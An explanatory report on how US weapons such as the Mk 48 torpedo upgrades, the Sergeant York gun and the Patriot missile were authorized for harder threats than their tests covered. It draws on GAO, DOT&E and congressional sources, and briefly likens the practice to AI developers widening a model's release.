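# Authorizing weapons and AI models for harder threats than they were tested against

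## How the Pentagon authorizes a weapon for wider use

Armed forces use test and evaluation to find out how well a weapon performs before they depend on it. In the United States, the results inform official decisions about whether to build the weapon in quantity, which units receive it, and which missions and enemies they may use it for. A system's authorized use is the set of users, missions and threats for which officials have released it, and it often grows over the system's life. For example, officials may assign an air defense missile that has hit slow targets on a test range to stop fast ones before any crew has fired it at a fast target. Companies that develop advanced AI models face a similar decision when they open a model to more people, or to more dangerous work, than their tests covered.

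Authorizing a weapon for harder threats than it was tested against relies on a bridging argument, a reason to believe that a result in one threat class holds in another. A threat class is a group of threats that stress a system in the same way, such as subsonic cruise missiles. American weapons programs have left a long public record of bridging arguments and how they turned out, largely because Congress requires independent reports on how weapons perform in tests.

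### Developmental and operational tests

*Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, distinguishes developmental from operational testing. Contractors and government engineers run developmental tests, usually under controlled conditions, to get feedback on a design and check it against its technical specifications. The government runs operational tests, in which ordinary users attempt the mission in realistic conditions against a realistic enemy. A torpedo might detect a steady target at the specified distance in a developmental test but lose a submarine that turns, dives and releases decoys in an operational test.

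Testers rarely have the real enemy weapon, so they use a surrogate, a target or other stand-in that imitates it. American submarines play the enemy in torpedo tests, for example. If a surrogate lacks some feature of the threat, that feature goes untested, however many shots the crews fire. Good surrogates are chronically scarce. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon office that independently judges whether weapons work, lists dozens of gaps in test resources. The Navy, for instance, still needs a mobile target that accurately represents a diesel-electric submarine.

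Computer simulation can fill some gaps in testing. Before officials rely on a simulation, engineers validate it by comparing its output with data from real tests. An official then accredits it for a stated purpose. The Navy's torpedo simulator, the Environment Centric Weapons Analysis Facility, connects real torpedo hardware to a simulated ocean. DOT&E described its validation as a comparison of the simulator's results with those of exercise torpedoes in the water. The Navy began by validating the simulator against submarines and postponed the work on surface ships until a later torpedo upgrade. Accreditation is therefore limited too, because good agreement with firings against submarines gives little reason to trust the simulator for surface ships.

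### The test office and its verdicts

Congress created DOT&E (the test office) in 1983. Until then, each military service largely tested and graded the weapons it wanted to buy, and its test reports passed through officials with a stake in the purchase. Critics in Congress complained that tests were unrealistic and that bad results reached lawmakers late or softened. Senators David Pryor, a Democrat, and William Roth, a Republican, led the effort to set up an independent office, which the Pentagon opposed. The test office says its job is to support the fielding of weapons that work in combat "regardless of the competing acquisition priorities."

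The office gives up to four verdicts on a system, and separately judges whether the testing was adequate to support them. The table defines each verdict and shows how many of the systems the office could assess received a favorable one. Fiscal years run from October to September.

| Verdict | Meaning | Favorable, fiscal 2016–24 | Favorable, fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | Typical crews can accomplish the mission with the system against the expected enemy | 89 of 167 | 4 of 11 |
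| Suitable | Units can keep the system working and use it safely, given its reliability, upkeep and training | 77 of 159 | 3 of 13 |
| Survivable | The system and its crew can avoid or withstand attack, including cyberattack | 40 of 132 | 6 of 12 |
| Lethal | The weapon does the required damage to its target | No tally in the summary | No tally in the summary |

Over nine years, only about half of the systems earned the verdict "effective". Some of the others were partly effective. A system can miss the verdict because it cannot complete one of several missions or because it performs badly in some conditions. Most of these programs had years of engineering behind them when they reached the test office, so the figures give a rough idea of how often realistic testing reveals a serious problem that earlier work had missed or left uncorrected.

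In fiscal 2025, DOT&E published 28 system evaluations, and in 10 of them it had too little data from early fielding and early operational testing to make a full assessment. It judged the adequacy of testing in 26 evaluations, rating it adequate in 16, partly adequate in 6 and inadequate in 4. One of the causes it named was a lack of operational testing before early fielding, which means sending a system to operational forces before its main operational test is complete.

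### What the law controls

A large weapons program normally starts manufacturing in small batches, which is called low-rate initial production. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, this stage provides representative units for operational testing, establishes a first production base and allows an orderly increase in output. Crews use these early units in the initial operational test. Full-rate production, with its large orders, comes after the test.

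Section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code makes that order a legal requirement. A major weapons program may not go beyond low-rate production until its initial operational test is complete. The director of the test office must approve the plan for operational testing in writing before it starts, and decides how many units the testers need. The contractor's employees may not take part unless the Pentagon plans for them to support the system in combat too. After the test, the director reports whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the items "actually tested" are effective and suitable for combat. Congress must receive the same report as the secretary of defense, in the same form, before the Pentagon makes its final decision on full-rate production.

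The section also bars a program from counting an assessment based exclusively on computer modeling, simulation or program documents as the operational test. A program may still combine a few live firings with thousands of simulated ones, and Congress left the mixture to the director's judgment.

Section 4172 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* also requires live-fire testing. Testers fire likely enemy munitions at a vehicle or aircraft built to protect its crew, loaded with its normal fuel and explosives. They fire a missile or major munition at appropriate targets configured for combat. The secretary may waive the full tests by certifying to Congress that they would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, but must explain how the Pentagon will evaluate the system instead. The president may suspend any part of the section during war or mobilization.

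Both provisions leave room for authorized use to widen. They restrict production, so a service can send weapons from the early batches into operations without breaking the production rule. Section 4172 requires separate live-fire tests for an upgrade that is likely to change a system's survivability or lethality significantly, but neither section requires new tests when commanders assign an unchanged weapon to a harder threat. Whether anyone tests it again then depends on policy, the test plan and the people in charge.

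### Routes to early fielding

The most common way to speed up the process starts when a commander in the field submits a statement of urgent need describing a danger that existing equipment cannot handle. If senior officials agree, the program can follow a shortened procedure that the Pentagon calls urgent capability acquisition. This is one of four acquisition pathways that GAO considers relevant to weapons testing. The others are the traditional route (major capability acquisition), a "middle tier" for rapid prototyping and fielding, and a pathway for software.

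If the Pentagon decides to begin operational use of a major program before the full-rate production decision, the director must send Congress an early fielding report "as soon as practicable." This requirement dates from 2006 and is in section 4171 of the U.S. Code. Because the deadline runs from the decision to begin use, the report can reach Congress after the weapon has reached its users. The report informs lawmakers and commanders of the risk, but the Pentagon can go ahead without the director's consent.

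The Army makes a further decision, called materiel release, before it hands equipment to units. A full release certifies that the equipment is safe, suitable and supportable with parts and training. A conditional release lets units have equipment with known shortfalls, subject to stated limits and a plan for correcting the shortfalls. An urgent release meets a commander's immediate need, and the receiving command accepts the known limitations. The value of a conditional release depends on someone tracking the conditions until engineers have met them.

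Missile defense received much more freedom. In January 2002 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld established the Missile Defense Agency and exempted it from the usual requirements documents and much of the standard acquisition sequence. The agency could put parts of the system into service while still developing them. In 2017 Congress amended section 4171 of the U.S. Code so that the limit on production expressly covers elements of the ballistic missile defense system.

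### The Mk 48 torpedo upgrade

The Mk 48 is the heavyweight torpedo that American submarines fire at ships and other submarines. It entered service in 1972, and the Navy now improves it mainly through new software. A software version called Advanced Processor Build 5 was supposed to make the torpedo better at detecting and classifying targets.

Operational testing against submarines began in September 2018, when crews fired 14 upgraded torpedoes at an American nuclear submarine and an Australian diesel submarine. They fired 38 more at American nuclear submarines between November 2018 and August 2019. Fleet training over the same months included 25 firings at surface ships. In May 2019, before the test was finished, the Navy fielded the software and began loading it onto torpedoes in its wartime inventory. A limit on production does little to prevent this when the upgrade is software for weapons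 the Navy already owns.

The release covered use against surface ships as well as submarines, although the Navy did not declare the upgrade ready for operational testing against ships until October 2019. DOT&E submitted its classified early fielding report on September 23, four months after the release. In its public summary, DOT&E said it had too little data to call the upgrade effective or suitable. It saw no apparent loss of performance compared with the previous software, and improvement in some tactically relevant scenarios, but noted that one of the primary modifications remained untested.

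The Navy finished the torpedo test in September 2021 after 193 firings at sea, 66 more than planned, but it fired fewer than planned in some specified conditions that the planners had thought important. DOT&E's *Mk 48 Torpedo Modifications* for fiscal 2021 reports that the Navy fell short because submarines were unavailable in places with the right ocean environment, fleet events took priority, and testers favored free play over scripted scenarios.

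In its final verdict in April 2022, the test office found the upgrade effective and suitable, with significantly better performance against surface ships and similar or better performance against submarines. But the fiscal 2022 edition of DOT&E's *Mk 48 Torpedo Modifications* explains that the office could not assess the torpedo against submarines that used certain countermeasures to evade it, or in acoustically challenging waters. The office had agreed to defer some of those tests, partly because it lacked a representative surrogate. The finding of "effective" therefore applied to most mission environments, but not to some of the hardest ones.

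The deferral also weakened the evidence for later versions. The Navy wants to use its simulator to cut live firings for a future upgrade, Build 6, to about half the number planned for Build 5. Validating the simulator for the difficult environments requires live data from those environments, and the Build 5 test did not produce enough. As of the end of fiscal 2024, the Navy expected better countermeasure surrogates to be ready for operational tests starting in fiscal 2028, more than eight years after the first release of Build 5.

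The Navy repeated the procedure with less evidence. In late 2022 it requested another software change, the Shallow Water Urgent Build, to meet a classified urgent need. Crews fired 18 torpedoes in two test events the following summer. According to DOT&E's *Mk 48 Torpedo Modifications* for fiscal 2023, one new feature worked as designed and could improve the performance of a single torpedo in the intended scenario. But the tests represented the threat too narrowly to assess the whole mission, and the data did not support a comparison with the older software when a crew fires several torpedoes. The Navy fielded the build in March 2024, with its performance over the full mission still undetermined. This time the early fielding report came a month before the release, according to DOT&E's *Mk 48 Torpedo Modifications* for fiscal 2024.

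### The case for fielding early

In June 2025 GAO found that 79 major defense programs expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver their first capability. Soldiers who already face a threat cannot wait that long. For them, the relevant comparison is between the new weapon and the equipment they have now, if any, and a weapon with known faults may protect them better. A program can sometimes show that a new weapon is better than the old one well before it can show that the new weapon meets every requirement.

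The May 2019 torpedo release was fairly defensible. The Navy had results from dozens of firings and no sign that the new software did worse than the old, though the untested modification left a real gap in the evidence. The 2024 release is harder to defend on the public evidence, because the tests did not support the comparison with the older software across the whole scenario. The urgent need is classified, so outsiders cannot weigh it against that weakness in the testing.

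The Pentagon had a stronger reason to move quickly on mine-resistant vehicles. By 2007 roadside bombs were killing American troops in Iraq, many of them in Humvees, whose flat undersides protected poorly against blasts from below. That January the Pentagon signed contracts with nine manufacturers for heavy vehicles with raised, V-shaped hulls that deflect such blasts. In May, Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the vehicles the department's highest purchasing priority. Testers at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland set off explosives under sample vehicles while factories built more, and the Pentagon sent thousands to Iraq as testing continued.

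The Pentagon could move quickly without making the test easy, because engineers could reproduce the threat, a bomb under a vehicle, on a range and use the troops' existing vehicles as a baseline. The explosion at Aberdeen closely resembled the explosion in Iraq, so the bridging argument from test to combat was short. That argument did not cover every other condition of use, such as terrain. Many of the new vehicles proved too heavy and unwieldy for Afghanistan's rough ground, and in 2009 the Pentagon ordered a lighter, more mobile type for that war.

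Early fielding also gives programs less reason to finish testing. Once a system is in service, a missing test no longer delays its delivery, and the test has to compete with fleet exercises and the next upgrade for ships, crews and money. The Mk 48's countermeasure tests slipped from one software version to another in this way. Testing also does not cause all of the delay that early fielding avoids. GAO traces many late schedules to unrealistic plans whose flaws are discovered during tests. If such a system is fielded sooner, operational units discover the flaws instead.

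### The rules in 2026

The statutory production gate was still in force in late 2026. A copy of the U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs* last checked for updates on November 12 has the same wording as the official text described above. Pentagon policy, however, has moved toward speed. The *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, published in November 2025 by the Department of War (the administration's current name for the Department of Defense), calls for a "mandate to accept more risk." It returns oversight of testing to the military services for most programs and moves approval of middle-tier programs down to the lowest permissible level. The test office had already received orders in May 2025 to cut staff and drop functions that no statute requires.

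Congress has pushed in the same direction. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which the president signed on December 18, 2025, contains major acquisition reforms, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for FY 2026 Emphasizes Reforms, Speed, and Efficiencies* (Berger, Vera and Johnson, 2026). *FY 2026 NDAA*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the act as an attempt to reorient the whole acquisition process toward speed, best value and weapon readiness.

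The Pentagon has rewritten only some of its detailed rules. The *Policies and Guides Change Log*, kept by the Pentagon's acquisition university (DAU), lists a new process for setting military requirements from January 15, 2026, and a revision of the main instruction on acquisition pathways on April 8. Its latest entry for operational testing is a December instruction, the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.98* (2024). That instruction covers systems bought through both regular and "non-standard" channels, so a fast pathway does not by itself exempt a weapon from the test rules. GAO reported that, as of March 2026, the Pentagon was planning to revise its test policies too.

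## The Sergeant York gun: specifications met, helicopters missed

The Sergeant York was a mobile anti-aircraft gun that the U.S. Army began developing in 1977, six years before Congress created the test office. It carried twin 40-millimeter cannons, a radar and a computer on a tank chassis. The Army planned to buy 614 of them, for about $4 billion, to travel with its tanks and protect them from Soviet jets and helicopters. In the first half of 1985 the gun met most of the specifications in its contract but failed to protect friendly forces from helicopters in mock battles. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger canceled it that August.

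### A fast program with safeguards

The Army wanted the gun in service by October 1983, about six and a half years after the program began. Seven large Army weapons developed in more conventional ways took nearly 12 years on average, according to GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986).

To save time, the Army gave Ford Aerospace and General Dynamics 29 months to build competing prototypes and mostly left them alone. It set 12 firm requirements and let each company trade away any of 43 others to cut costs. Ford, for instance, left out night vision. General John Guthrie, who picked the two finalists, told European Stars and Stripes (1985) that he had instructed the program manager to keep other people out of the project. After a shoot-off, the winner would finish developing the gun while building the first production models.

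This schedule left little time for testing before production. The Army postponed tests of durability and cold-weather operation until the factory was running. It also postponed any full evaluation of whether soldiers could operate and maintain the gun and how well it worked as part of a larger force in combat. Officials recognized the risk but believed several safeguards made it acceptable.

The main technical safeguard was a rule that the companies use proven components. Ford combined an old tank chassis and twin Bofors guns with a radar adapted from the F-16 fighter, according to Moyer's MIT engineering thesis, *Testing and Evaluation of Military Systems in a High Stakes Environment* (2010). The Army reasoned that connecting parts that already worked would take less time than designing an all-new weapon. But the parts had been proven only in their earlier uses. The F-16's radar had found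 aircraft from the air, and now it had to find helicopters hovering among trees and hills from the ground. GAO concluded that connecting the parts and adapting them to a weapon they weren't designed for was apparently harder than the Army had expected.

Ford's contract of May 1981 gave the Army three yearly options to buy guns at fixed prices, which Ford had offered while it was still competing for the work. The options covered 50 guns in the first year, 96 in the second and 130 in the third. Each came due on a set date, whether or not the gun had been shown to work by then. The fixed prices kept costs stable, which GAO called commendable, but they also made waiting expensive. When auditors urged caution, Army officials answered that a delay would cost them a favorable price.

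The contract also included an unusually broad warranty, under which Ford had to correct design defects at no extra charge. However, the warranty applied only if the gun failed to meet its specifications in a developmental test. If the gun met them and then failed in a realistic battle, Ford had no duty to fix it. GAO expected that meeting the specifications would bring some benefit in combat, but the Army had no guarantee of that.

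### Production ahead of the evidence

In January 1980 GAO suggested developing both prototypes further before choosing one. The Pentagon replied that the missing durability tests were unlikely to affect the choice. Both prototypes then proved so immature that the Army dropped a planned 30-day demonstration and started the shoot-off late, but it still chose Ford.

A follow-up test that ended in January 1982 did not show that Ford had corrected all the faults. Officials justified the first production order that May by saying that the gun met most of its performance requirements and had made enough progress. A durability and reliability test called for firing 15,000 rounds and driving 4,000 miles. Connor (1984), a GAO official, told the Senate that the gun fired only about 3,600 rounds and broke down so often that it traveled less than 300 miles. In its data sheet for Congress, the Pentagon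 said only that testers had conducted fewer events than planned. The second option brought the Army's orders to 146 guns.

The first production gun arrived in March 1984, about five months late. By then the Pentagon's senior research official was worried enough to tell the Army not to place the third order until it had solid results from realistic testing. That summer the Army tested three guns for five days at Fort Bliss, Texas. The crews hit moving targets and tracked several aircraft at once, according to Connor, but the gun had trouble keeping up with tanks and coping with jamming at longer distances. The test lacked fully trained troops, settled tactics and the usual spare parts, and the contractor handled repairs. GAO considered the results inconclusive.

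The 1984 tests also led to the best-known accusation against the program. Defense Media Network's *DIVAD Wasn't a 'Cure All,' After All* reports that Representative Denny Smith of Oregon accused the Army of faking some results, including those of tests in which drones carried radar reflectors. According to a press report cited in Senate hearings, the gun succeeded only after testers attached several reflectors to the target. The Army told Congress that critics had misinterpreted the results. Moyer, drawing on the hearings, adds that the rotors on the mock helicopters turned too slowly for the gun's radar to lock on. Doppler radar detects moving objects by how their motion changes the echo's frequency, and little on a hovering helicopter moves except the rotor.

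Given that explanation, using a reflector may have been innocent, because it can make up for a poor surrogate. But a reflector can also hide a real weakness in finding helicopters. The accusation of fakery remains unproven. Smith made another accusation after the 1985 tests, when he said that the Army had blown up drones after the gun fired to make misses look like hits. According to European Stars and Stripes' *Problems with antiaircraft gun reported* (1985), the Army replied that it destroyed the drones because they had strayed out of the safety zone.

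### The two tests of 1985

Weinberger put off the third order and called for a larger round of tests, which cost $54 million. Congress provided money for more guns on the condition that Weinberger certify that the weapon "meets or exceeds the performance specifications of its contract," as Time reported that September. Read literally, this condition could be met without showing that the gun could protect a tank from a helicopter.

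The initial production test, a developmental test that ran from December 1984 to May 1985, checked the gun against its contract. The gun met 141 of the 163 specifications tested, or about 87 percent. Army evaluators considered 7 of the 22 failures particularly significant. Those 7 included poor reliability, vulnerability to certain countermeasures, a problem with the fuze that sets off shells near an aircraft, and mistakes in identifying some incoming objects. The total of 141 is a poor measure of these problems because it weights every specification equally.

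The operational test, which ran from April to June, was the first attempt to see how the gun performed in a realistic battle. Crews and pilots fought mock battles at Fort Hunter Liggett in California, using lasers instead of ammunition, and crews also fired live rounds at drones. The test revealed problems with maintenance as well as combat performance. The table gives the main reliability and maintenance figures GAO reported from both tests.

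| Measure | Test | Required | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours between failures, power and actuation subsystem | Production | 260 | 36 |
| Hours between failures, whole gun | Production | 37 | 21 |
| Share of time available for operations, leaving out waits for parts and paperwork | Operational | 90% | 64% at most |
| Share of time available, counting those waits | Operational | 90% | 33% (estimate) |
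| Average time to repair | Operational | 0.5 to 1 hour, depending on who did the repair | 2 hours |

The helicopters caused a more basic problem. The gun could hit targets about four kilometers away, but in the mock battles, pilots playing Soviet crews could hover up to six kilometers from the tanks and destroy the forces that the gun was supposed to protect. The Congressional Budget Office's *Army Air Defense for Forward Areas* (1986) explains that a helicopter with long-range antitank missiles can attack from five or six kilometers away while hovering as low as 20 meters. Air defense weapons usually sit up to a kilometer behind the leading troops, so they need a range of at least seven or eight kilometers to reach the helicopter.

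The Army objected that this standard was unfair. Reports from the war in Afghanistan of a Soviet helicopter that could attack from six kilometers came after the Army had planned its gun. James Ambrose, the under secretary of the Army, told European Stars and Stripes that the threat was largely theoretical, because Soviet pilots would struggle to hit anything at that distance amid Europe's clouds and hills. Senior Pentagon officials overruled the Army and made six kilometers the standard.

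Ambrose had a point about terrain, since a hill that hides a helicopter can also hide a tank, but that doesn't justify the decision to produce the gun. According to European Stars and Stripes, the Pentagon's view of the threat had begun to change before the Army chose a contractor in 1981. From then on, anyone could compare the two ranges without a firing test. The contract still described a gun for closer targets, so meeting its specifications was almost no evidence that the gun could handle the newer class of threat.

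The gun had weaknesses against helicopters besides its range. Officials familiar with the results told European Stars and Stripes that the software was never able to distinguish low-flying targets, especially hovering helicopters, from trees, rocks and hills. The Christian Science Monitor's *Gun designed to protect ground troops* (1985) also reported that the radar could not reliably track even slow helicopters at low altitude.

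### Better than the Vulcan

Before the mock battles, the Army's Training and Doctrine Command had decided that the Sergeant York would count as effective if friendly losses to air attack were 27 to 36 percent lower than with the Vulcan, the 1960s gun the Army wanted to replace. If a force with Vulcans lost 100 vehicles, for example, the Sergeant York would pass by cutting the losses to between 64 and 73.

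This was a low standard, because the Vulcan had a range of only 1,200 meters and, according to the Congressional Budget Office, offered little defense against helicopters attacking from long range. A gun could beat the Vulcan by the required margin while the force it protected still suffered heavy losses. The comparison can help a commander who must choose between two guns already on hand, but it does not show that the better gun can handle the enemy or that the improvement is worth billions of dollars.

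Several organizations then studied the results. The first, the Army's Combat Developments Experimentation Center, doubted that 51 valid 30-minute trials, held in widely varying conditions, were enough to support the official comparison. *Human Factors Performance Data for Future Forward Area Air Defense Systems (FAADS)* (Babbitt, Seven and Muckler, 1989) reports only 29 valid mock battles with the Sergeant York. Given the small number of trials, the center gave more weight to individual opportunities to engage an aircraft, of which the Sergeant York had more than 1,200, and it concluded that the gun had been ineffective.

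Counting opportunities gave the center a larger sample, but opportunities within one battle share the same crew, terrain and weather, so 1,200 of them provide less information than 1,200 independent tests would. The opportunities also don't measure how much of the force survived, which was the basis of the official standard.

The Army's Operational Test and Evaluation Agency went back to whole trials but excluded some because it judged that the aircraft involved had posed no threat to friendly forces. The exclusions are defensible because a battle without a threat is a poor test of protection, but they depended on the evaluators' judgment and shrank a sample that the center already considered too small. The agency concluded that the gun met the Vulcan standard, though it acknowledged the standard's limitations. It also found that the gun failed its requirements for availability and repair.

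A third Army evaluation, finished in the office of the Secretary of the Army on August 22, became the official position. It found that the Sergeant York was significantly better than the Vulcan but still had some shortcomings to correct. According to GAO, the evaluation no longer mentioned the standard's limitations.

The test office reviewed the same data and agreed that the gun was better than the Vulcan, but only marginally. Its director, Jack Krings, said the gun was "not operationally effective in adequately protecting friendly forces during simulated combat." The gun had shot down too few helicopters, and the force had suffered heavy losses. The office also found the gun unsuitable because it was out of service so often.

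The two verdicts agreed more than their wording suggests, because the Army also conceded that the gun was ineffective against hovering helicopters. They differed mainly because the Army judged the gun by whether it beat the Vulcan, while the test office judged it by whether it protected the troops. The test office's standard was the right one for deciding whether to rely on the gun in a war with the Soviet Union.

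### The cancellation and the Pentagon's reply

Weinberger accepted the test office's assessment and announced the cancellation on August 27, 1985. The Pentagon had spent about $1.8 billion and received some 65 guns. Weinberger said the possible improvements over existing weapons were too small to justify the cost, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Drops Gun After Seven Years and $1.8 Billion*. Ford responded that the gun had met the Army's contractual specifications, although Army evaluators had found that it missed 22 of them. Many Army leaders had wanted to keep it, arguing that Ford could improve it during production and that troops needed a radar-directed gun for night and bad weather.

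Their concern about the troops was legitimate. Without a replacement, the Army kept the Vulcan, and the Congressional Budget Office found that none of the Army's forward weapons could engage helicopters much beyond three kilometers. But the Sergeant York could not have engaged helicopters at five or six kilometers either.

In its March 1986 reply to GAO, the Pentagon agreed that the test results justified the cancellation but disputed the suggestion that the Army's evaluations had grown more favorable as they moved up the hierarchy. It said the first report was written before all the trials had been analyzed in detail, and that the final assessment had more and better data. It also stressed that the Army had called the gun ineffective against helicopters standing off beyond its design range. This is a fair defense of the final evaluators, but their evaluation still used the weak Vulcan standard.

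The Pentagon also told the auditors that it needed no new guidance on risk, because suitable rules had existed all along and officials had deliberately chosen an unusual strategy with Congress's knowledge. GAO answered that someone had to enforce those rules. It was particularly concerned about early production, because the Army had started building the gun without confirming that the gun could do its basic job of protecting troops from helicopters. The limit on full-rate production that Congress enacted in 1983 would not have prevented this.

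Moyer is more sympathetic, and suggests that the gun may have been sound and that the Army lost it because thin testing left the program unable to answer its critics. The M1 tank program was similarly rushed and heavily criticized, but the Army drove the tank 19,097 miles in one operational test, against a goal of 12,500, and retested its troublesome engine at length after repairs. The comparison is persuasive on reliability, where more testing and repair might have helped the Sergeant York too, but much less so on helicopters, because more testing would not have given the gun another two kilometers of range.

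### Why the rocket launcher succeeded

The Army bought the Multiple Launch Rocket System, a vehicle that fires salvos of artillery rockets, under a similar strategy. Two companies competed, the Army held a combined developmental and operational test, and the winner finished development while starting production. The launcher entered service in March 1983, just over six years after the program began and only four months late.

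The launcher had a much easier task than the Sergeant York. According to GAO, it resembled a piece of artillery and did not have to find individual aircraft or tanks, or hit moving targets. It needed no radar, and it did not have to fight at the front beside the tanks. Firing such a weapon at an area on a test range is fairly close to firing it at one in war. The Sergeant York faced pilots who could change their height, distance and timing to defeat it, and a controlled test left most of that out.

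Unlike the original Sergeant York plan, the launcher's program also included an operational test of production models before the decision on full-scale production. The launcher still had reliability and accuracy problems at that point, but its reliability was only 1 percent below the minimum, and the second operational test may have given officials more confidence to go ahead. GAO reviewed the rocket program only briefly, and its comparison cannot separate the benefit of the extra test from the benefit of the easier task.

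## Patriot: from aircraft to ballistic missiles

While the Sergeant York was failing its tests, the Army was sending units in Germany a larger air defense weapon, the Patriot missile system. Engineers built it to shoot down aircraft and later adapted it to stop Soviet short-range ballistic missiles. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi missiles that flew faster than the Soviet ones and broke apart as they fell. President George H. W. Bush announced near-perfect results. The Army later lowered its estimate of the success rate to 59 percent, and auditors found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9 percent of engagements.

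### From aircraft to Soviet missiles

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station, a power plant and typically eight launchers with four missiles each. The radar tracks the target and the Patriot missile together, and a computer on the ground steers the missile. In the Patriot missile used in 1991, a small radar sensed when the target was near and set off a warhead that sprayed metal fragments, so the missile did not have to hit its target.

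Patriot's original requirements included defense against short-range ballistic missiles, but the Army's Training and Doctrine Command dropped that requirement early. It did so because stopping aircraft was hard enough and because it thought ballistic missiles were too inaccurate to pose much threat to military targets, according to *Patriot PAC-2 Development and Deployment in the Gulf War* (Sherman, 2003), a case study based largely on interviews with the program's managers.

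The aircraft version had to pass a demanding operational test. In 1983 soldiers tested production equipment at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, and it broke down so often that the Army's testers ended the trial early. The Army postponed full-rate production while Raytheon, the manufacturer, corrected the faults. Patriot passed a new test in 1984 and went to Germany the next year.

The Army then returned to ballistic missiles, with the Soviet SS-21 as the main threat. The first upgrade, PAC-1, changed only the software. It made the radar search higher and sent the Patriot up the target's descent path. The second upgrade, PAC-2, added a faster fuze and heavier fragments. An aircraft full of holes will probably crash before it reaches its target, but a damaged ballistic missile keeps falling, so the defender has to destroy the warhead or push it off course.

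In September 1986 a Patriot intercepted a Lance, an American missile similar to the SS-21. According to *The Patriot Air Defense System*, an Army history, the test showed that Patriot could knock such a missile off course but was unlikely to destroy its warhead. In 1987 a Patriot intercepted another Patriot that engineers had set up to imitate recent ballistic missiles. The Army approved PAC-2 for production in December 1988, after further tests of its fuze, warhead and software. According to Hildreth's 1992 study for Congress, *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*, the Army described PAC-2's engineering tests against missile targets as completely successful.

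### A faster target that broke apart

When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Army had three PAC-2 missiles and was keeping them for operational tests it had not yet completed. It sent them to Saudi Arabia with "experimental" still stenciled on their sides. Factories then worked around the clock, and more than 400 PAC-2s had reached the Gulf by the time fighting started in January.

Iraq's main ballistic missile was the Al-Hussein, a modified Soviet Scud. American planners had paid little attention to the Scud because the Soviets were replacing it. The Iraqis had doubled the missile's range to about 600 kilometers by lengthening the fuel tanks and cutting the warhead from about 1,000 kilograms to 300. *Operation Desert Storm* (Davis, 1992), GAO testimony to Congress, put the Al-Hussein's speed at 6,500 to 7,200 feet per second, compared with 5,200 to 5,900 for the Soviet missiles that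 Patriot was designed to stop. The midpoint of the Al-Hussein's speeds is about 23 percent higher.

The extra speed made intercepts harder to time. In *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War*, MIT researchers Lewis and Postol (1993) estimated that a Patriot and a Scud typically approached each other at 3.0 to 3.5 kilometers per second. At that speed, a fuze that fires a thousandth of a second late shifts the explosion by 3 meters or more relative to the target. Patriot's fragments were lethal only within about 5 to 10 meters, and they flew too slowly to catch a Scud warhead that had already passed.

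The Iraqi changes also made the missile unstable. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) describes how it typically broke up on reentering the atmosphere. The warhead section fell ahead of a stream of debris, sometimes on a spiral path, and five missiles could look like fifteen on a radar screen. The published accounts of the 1986 and 1987 tests don't suggest that either target behaved this way.

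The bridging argument rested on simulation and on Patriot's adaptable software. After Colonel Bruce Garnett, the project manager, presented simulation results in Washington, the Army chief of staff and General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, decided to deploy PAC-2. Engineers changed the software in less than a week to handle the faster missile, and the Army ordered an emergency release while final tests continued. A simulation can model a higher speed once someone supplies the figure, but it cannot predict the effects of a missile breakup that its programmers do not expect.

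Sending Patriot was still a reasonable decision, for reasons that didn't depend on knowing how many warheads it destroyed. Troops in Saudi Arabia had no other weapon that could stop a Scud in flight, and even an uncertain defense was better than none. Patriot was also politically valuable in Israel, where the United States sent batteries after the first attacks to help persuade the government to stay out of the war.

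The worst attack exposed another difference between Patriot's original use and its new one, which was how long a battery ran at a time. On February 25, 1991, a Scud hit a barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. No Patriot was launched at it. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to a small calculation error that grew as the computer ran. After running continuously for more than 100 hours, the system was looking for the Scud in the wrong part of the sky. The Army had expected a battery to run for only a few hours before moving, so the error had mattered much less in the original use. Two weeks before the attack, the Army had received Israeli data showing a loss of accuracy.

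### How the success rate shrank

On February 15, Bush told Raytheon workers that Patriot had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds it had engaged, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed* (1992). An engagement means firing one or more Patriots at an incoming missile, and the whole war had about 44 engagements. The Army's estimates, which Sullivan and colleagues collected, fell over the next 14 months. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), which reviewed the Army's second study, gives the lowest official figure in the table.

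| Date | Source | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| February 1991 | President Bush | 41 of 42 Scuds intercepted |
| March 1991 | Army | 96% success |
| May 1991 | Army | 69% success |
| April 1992 | Army | 59% success, with high confidence of a warhead kill in 25% of engagements |
| September 1992 | GAO | Strong evidence of a warhead kill in about 9% of engagements |

These figures measure different things. The Army counted an engagement as a success if Patriot destroyed or disabled the warhead, or diverted it from the defended area. GAO looked for physical evidence such as a recovered warhead with Patriot fragments in it, or radar data showing a sharp slowdown and debris after the explosion. It found such evidence in about 4 of the 11 engagements that the Army rated as high-confidence kills. The rest had weaker support, such as computer data showing that a Patriot had come close.

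Patriot's displays had contributed to the early claims. When a missile exploded near where the computer predicted the target would be, the operator saw a "probable kill." But the fuze could go off at up to six times the distance at which the fragments were likely to destroy a warhead. Crowds and television audiences had even less evidence, because the explosions they saw in the sky could also be Patriots that had missed and blown themselves up.

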